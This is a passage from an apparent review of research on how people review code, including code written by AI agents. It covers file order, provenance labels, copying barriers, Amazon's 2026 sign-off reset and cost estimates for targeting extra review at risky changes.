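GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically by their location in the project, and most reviewers start at the top. A file in a folder called "api" therefore appears before one in "payments", regardless of which is riskier.

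In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether file order matters. They asked 106 people to review a Java change with five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained one defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

One defect was an unhandled corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was a missing "break", the statement that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the UK and then continued into the default case, which doubled that cost.

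| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

File position significantly affected whether reviewers found the corner-case defect (p = 0.011), but not whether they found the missing "break" (p = 0.346). The researchers describe the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower.

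Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for defects that take more mental effort to find. To notice the corner case, a reviewer has to compare the documentation with the code, whereas the missing "break" is a familiar pattern that people can spot without understanding the program. This is plausible, but people found the two defects about equally often overall, so the corner case was harder only in the sense of needing more thought. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of position for the missing "break". The 95% confidence interval for that defect runs from a 10-point disadvantage for the first file to a 28-point advantage, which includes an effect as large as the one for the corner case.

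Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% said afterwards that file order hadn't affected whether they found the corner case, so reviewers are unlikely to correct for the effect on their own.

The researchers also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files listed later received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. This supports the idea that reviewers pay less attention to files further down the list, though the study measured comments here, not defects found.

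Reordering files moves attention from some files to others, so it improves detection only if the files that move up need the attention more than those that move down. A tool that sorts files by risk therefore has to predict risk well, just like a tool that highlights lines. A bad prediction would do less damage in sorting than in highlighting, because the reviewer still sees every file in full and has no reason to assume that the later ones are correct.

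### Newer studies of file order

Two 2026 papers by the same team look at file order on a larger scale, but the team did not change the order for any reviewer or measure how many defects people found.

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers about reviewing pull requests with several files. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal, and 63.9% were worried or unsure about whether it made them miss bugs. Two-thirds wanted tools to group related files or let them choose the order. The survey shows demand for a better order but doesn't identify one that helps people find more defects. Developers' opinions are weak evidence on this question, because most participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues were wrong about whether a file's position had affected them.

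The second, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. The researchers counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it fixed a bug in it. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in change descriptions. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

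The correlation between position and missed bugs was only about 0.02, and the measure of missed bugs is very rough. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in more than half of all files, which seems far too many. The later fix may concern a fault that predates the reviewed change, or something that no reviewer could have foreseen. A file can also be thirtieth only if the pull request has at least 30 files, so part of the difference may come from the size of the change. The study therefore shows a weak association between file position and later fixes, but does not show that reordering files would prevent them.

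The same study found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten extra files. Splitting a large change might therefore improve the last file's chance of receiving a comment more than moving it up the list would.

### What should carry over to agents' code

The experiments by Braz, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and their colleagues all used code changes written by people. How far their results apply to changes written by coding agents depends on whether an effect comes from the reviewer or from the kind of fault in the code.

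The effect of the security instruction probably carries over to generated code, because it seems to work by changing what reviewers look for, which doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Participants were also to assume that all the tests passed, as is usual with an agent's pull request. The size of the effect is less certain. Automatic scanners can easily find a call to MD5, and a current agent would rarely choose it for passwords. The remaining security faults are more likely to be missing permission checks or mistaken assumptions about the rest of the system. A reviewer who doesn't know the system may look for these and still not find them. The log leak is a better guide to the effect on such faults than the weak hash, because each line of the leak looks ordinary.

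File order should also affect reviews of generated code, since reviewers' attention declines regardless of who wrote the files. The effect could be larger for agents' changes that span dozens of files, but Fregnan and colleagues tested only five. Grouping related files may also matter more in such changes. Davila and Nunes describe an experiment in which people with a larger working memory were better at finding defects that involve several parts of the code. Placing those parts next to each other should reduce how much a reviewer has to remember.

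The contents of existing checklists are less likely to carry over. As Akinola and Osofisan point out, checklists draw on past defects and can lead people to miss new kinds. A list based on programmers' mistakes probably won't include checks for descriptions that claim work missing from the diff, or for tests that contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A team could base a new list on mistakes its agents have made, but would have to update it as the models change.

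The results for the guided checklist can't safely be generalized even to experienced reviewers of human-written code. The checklist also takes more work for larger changes. If six questions apply to each method, a change with 40 methods requires 240 answers, which would give reviewers a strong incentive to click through the questions.

A direct test of the security instruction on generated code could be fairly small. If the instruction raised detection from 21% to 61%, as it did for the weak hash, about 25 reviewers per group would be enough to show the benefit. Testing whether it makes reviewers miss more ordinary bugs would take far more people, because each group would need about 385 reviews to reliably detect a fall in detection from 50% to 40%. To measure both effects, the experiment should put security faults and ordinary bugs into the agents' changes. It should also run long enough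 to show whether reviewers still follow the instruction after seeing it many times.

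## Labels, copying barriers and mandatory sign-off

A provenance label marks code as written by an AI system or a person. A copying barrier makes generated code harder to paste into a program, and a sign-off rule blocks a change until someone else approves it. A company can apply these measures to every change without analysing any code, but they only warn people or slow them down. Unlike a security instruction or a checklist, they don't name a kind of fault to look for, and unlike a required explanation or prediction, they leave reviewers to work out for themselves how to use the warning or the extra time.

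Some large projects already have rules about how code was produced. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers require contributors to tag AI-assisted work. The Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions, meaning code that the contributor has run but not read.

### What reviewers did with a label

Khojah and colleagues tested whether labelling code as AI-generated is enough to change how people review it. Their four files came from two popular open-source projects, in versions from before October 2021, so people had written all the code. The researchers told some participants that CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, had generated seven segments of 2 to 25 lines. The other participants saw the same code without labels, so any difference in behaviour came from the label.

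Participants looked at labelled code for longer, and the difference was largest for complex code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line segment and about 5 seconds (33%) longer on six lines with nested conditions. The label made hardly any difference for very short segments.

However, they didn't scan the labelled code more closely. Their eyes jumped about as far between resting points with the label as without it, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviews took longer without becoming more thorough. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because rereading the same lines also takes longer without shortening the jumps, and it might reveal a fault. The researchers didn't count the faults anyone found, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether labels improve detection.

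Besides identifying the code as AI-generated, the label gave the name of the tool, the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. It was written as a comment, and the editor highlighted both the comment and the code. In interviews, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven read it as documentation, and two did both. In one labelled function, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, while the function's own description mentioned Fahrenheit. Reviewers could not have noticed this mismatch from a label that read only "AI-generated".

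Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, or the highlighting may have caused it. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that sees only the code's origin and another that sees only the prompt. Khojah and colleagues came to see the prompt as valuable in itself and suggest that review tools show it on demand.

Twenty participants said the label hadn't changed what they looked for, and the other twelve said it had. People who trusted AI more tended to check labelled code for style and readability, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager expected more logical errors from people than from AI, and so paid less attention to the logic of labelled code. Khojah and colleagues partly blame these differences on company policies that ask developers to check AI-generated code carefully without explaining how.

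A label can also move attention away from the code. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. An agent's tests can contain the same mistake as its code, so this shift might be sensible only if someone else wrote the tests.

### Switching to the patch with a human name on it

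Labels can also affect which code people accept. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. They analysed the answers of 79 students and all 14 professionals, after excluding people who withheld consent or failed attention checks.

Each participant looked at four real vulnerabilities in Java projects, such as a fault that made an image library loop forever on a specially prepared file. For each one, they compared two patches and chose the better one. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI system the other, and let them change their minds. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The researchers randomly credited the chosen patch to either the person or the AI.

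| Share of choices that participants changed | Chosen patch credited to AI | Chosen patch credited to a person |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 17.2% (32 of 186) | 6.5% (12 of 186) |
| Students | 19.0% (30 of 158) | 6.3% (10 of 158) |
| Professionals | 7.1% (2 of 28) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

The difference for all participants is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but it comes entirely from the students. An equally large effect on professionals is still possible, because with 28 choices in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends at least 13 points either way.

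Most participants kept their choice whatever they learned about the patch's origin, and almost three-quarters of their later explanations didn't mention it. Participants who did mention it were more likely to switch, and some said they preferred human work. The experiment had no condition in which people reconsidered without being told the origin, so some of the gap may reflect extra trust in people rather than distrust of AI.

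### Why distrust isn't scrutiny

Both patches in each pair had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each fixed the vulnerability without changing anything else. Participants who switched because of the supposed author had therefore not discovered a fault in the patch they had just judged to be better. They doubted it because of false information about who wrote it.

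An accurate label can make people stricter without making them better at telling good code from bad. Suppose reviewers reject an additional 11% of labelled changes, roughly the gap in the patch experiment, without looking at them any more closely. If 5% of the changes are faulty, about 5% of the extra rejections will be of faulty changes and the other 95% will be of sound ones. Overreliance falls a little, but underreliance rises by the same proportion. In a project where agents write nearly everything, nearly every change has the label, so it doesn't distinguish one change from another.

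A label is better used to help reviewers decide how long to spend on a change. If AI-written changes in a project contain more faults than other changes, reviewers have good reason to check them for longer. They still have to find the faults themselves, because the label doesn't show where the faults are.

Labels may also make reviewers less careful with unlabelled code. Participants kept 93.5% of the patches they believed a person had written, although an AI system had written those too. If a developer submits an agent's code without a label, reviewers may trust it just as much. A tagging rule like the Linux kernel's depends on contributors to follow it, so a missing tag is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

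### Code that fails when pasted

A copying barrier acts earlier, when a developer moves code from a chat window into a program. *Do Not Copy/Paste* (Olatunji, Klein and Djire, 2026) describes one made by instructing language models to put invisible characters into the names of variables and functions. The code looks normal, but Python reports an error when someone pastes and runs it. The user has to retype or repair the affected names, and the researchers hope this makes people read the code.

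They first measured how often the barrier works by taking the programming problems that a model normally solved correctly and counting the share for which the altered solution caused a syntax error. With invisible characters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 99.7% on a set of simple Python exercises. GPT-5.2 reached only 0.6% on the same exercises but 84.6% on another set. Other versions of the barrier, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, were just as inconsistent.

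The researchers then ran a pilot with 18 people, who did two small Python tasks with GPT-5.2. One group had the barrier with invisible characters and the other had no barrier. The paper doesn't give the group sizes. Participants rated their own behaviour from 1 to 5, and the tool counted their attempts to submit a solution.

| Average | Barrier, task 1 | Barrier, task 2 | No barrier, task 1 | No barrier, task 2 |
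|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the code (rating) | 4.00 | 3.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted it unchanged (rating) | 3.83 | 3.17 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Understood it (rating) | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Frustration (rating) | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attempts | 3.35 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

The design almost guaranteed the rise in editing, since pasted code wouldn't run until someone edited it. Deleting invisible characters would count as a modification even if the person learned nothing about the program. The higher ratings for understanding are more interesting, and one participant said the barrier "forced me to read and fully understand the code". But people judge their own understanding poorly, and those who have just spent several attempts on a program may well feel that they know it better. Olatunji and colleagues didn't test what participants understood or give them faulty code to catch.

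The clearest drawback is that people with the barrier needed more attempts, about two and a half times as many on the first task and three times as many on the second. The extra attempts could be rounds of careful repair or repeated failures to remove invisible characters. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell real engagement from workarounds, and propose logging every exchange with the model in a larger study.

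Users can also easily avoid the barrier by asking the model for clean code or running the text through a program that removes unusual characters. Olatunji and colleagues present it as a research probe, not a finished product. They warn that hidden characters can disrupt screen readers and would be deceptive without disclosure.

Copying barriers don't suit pull requests from coding agents, because an agent writes directly to the project's files and nobody pastes anything. A barrier might make the developer who requested the code think about it earlier, but it wouldn't affect how a colleague reviews the result.

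### Amazon's 90-day reset

Sign-off rules have attracted more attention than any other measure in this section, mostly because of Amazon. In March 2026, the company's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop in an internal note.

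NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes the measure as a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

How much this had to do with AI is disputed. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, writes that an early version of a document for a meeting about the outages named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the company, junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. These denials are compatible with the reported reset if the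 reset covered every change to the 335 systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

Amazon does not appear to have published any results. The number of incidents alone would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because a week with four severe ones is unusual and calmer weeks would probably have followed without any new rule. A fair test would have started the rule on a random half of the 335 systems and compared them with the rest. Amazon also says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access after an earlier incident in its cloud business, but it does not report what the reviews have caught.

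In the one incident that did involve an AI tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second reviewer would have prevented the mistake only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked the advice against the real system. A two-approval rule doesn't prompt either reviewer to check the source or the advice, and each may assume that the other has looked more closely.

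Reviewers' time is also limited. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's developers each submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier, that the average change had about twice as many lines, and that a falling share got a review within 24 hours. Under these conditions, a rule that doubles the number of reviews could easily make each one shallower.

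### Twenty hours for one more defect

Suppose a team handles 200 pull requests a week, 5% of which contain a serious defect, and a new rule adds six minutes to every review. If the rule raises the detection rate by ten percentage points, then each week:

- added time = 200 × 6 minutes = 20 hours
- changes with a serious defect = 200 × 5% = 10
- extra defects found = 10 × 10% = 1

Spending twenty hours to catch one defect might be worthwhile. A defect that stops customers from paying for six hours loses a company far more money than it pays one engineer for half a week. Adding a second reviewer to every change would take longer per defect. If ordinary review catches half of the serious defects, a second reviewer who spends 40 minutes on each change and finds half of the rest would catch 2.5 more in 133 hours, or one per 53 hours.

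The weak point is the assumed ten-point rise, because none of the studies of labels, copying barriers or sign-off rules measured how many more defects people found. If the true rise is two points, the team spends 100 hours per extra defect found, and if it is zero, the team finds no extra defects in the 20 hours.

The best evidence that a delay alone can help comes from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals, in which a 30-second wait was one of the three designs that together reduced overreliance. But those participants could see the right answer in the photograph, while a reviewer who has to wait six minutes in front of an unfamiliar diff can't, and may not spend the time reviewing.

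The team couldn't easily settle the question from its own records either. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 defective changes in each group. Collecting enough for both groups at ten a week would take about a year and a half, longer than seeding defects, and the team would also have to learn about every defect its reviewers missed.

### Slowing down only the risky changes

In the example, 190 of the 200 changes have no serious defect, so 19 of the 20 added hours go to those changes. A team can reduce this waste by choosing which changes to slow down.

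Adams and colleagues describe a model at Meta that scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. In their example, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If the team had an equally good score for serious defects, the riskiest 20 changes would contain six of the ten defects.

| Measure | Added hours per week | Extra serious defects found | Hours per extra defect |
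|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on every change | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Six minutes on the riskiest 20 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Second reviewer for every change | 133 | 2.5 | 53 |
| Second reviewer for the riskiest 20 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 8.9 |

Limiting the six minutes to risky changes keeps 60% of the benefit in a tenth of the time. Under the blanket rule, the team spends 18 hours on the other 180 changes and finds only 0.4 defects in them, or one per 45 hours. It would find more defects than under the blanket rule, and still save time, if it spent most of those 18 hours on a second reviewer for the riskiest changes.

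These figures depend on the risk score. For the model that Liu and colleagues describe, also at Meta, the equivalent share was only a little over 40%. At 40%, the six minutes would find 0.4 extra defects at 5 hours each, and the second reviewer would find one in 13.3 hours, which is as many as the blanket rule finds, still in less time. Even with a score no better than chance, each defect would take 20 hours to find, the same as under the blanket rule. A small team without Meta's records could start with a simple rule, such as selecting changes to payments or permissions.

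Meta has removed human review from many changes that appear low-risk. Its system had approved and merged more than 331,000 changes after automated checks. Production incidents were 50 times rarer among the changes it reviewed than among the others. Because the system selects changes that look safe, the difference doesn't show how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented.

Targeting can also backfire, because reviewers may take the absence of an extra step as a sign that a change is safe, much as some programmers assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. In the example, the 180 routine changes still contain four serious defects. If reviewers' detection rate on these fell by 15 percentage points, they would miss 0.6 more, which would cancel the gain from the six minutes spent on risky changes. The team could make this less likely by also applying the extra step to a few random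 routine changes.
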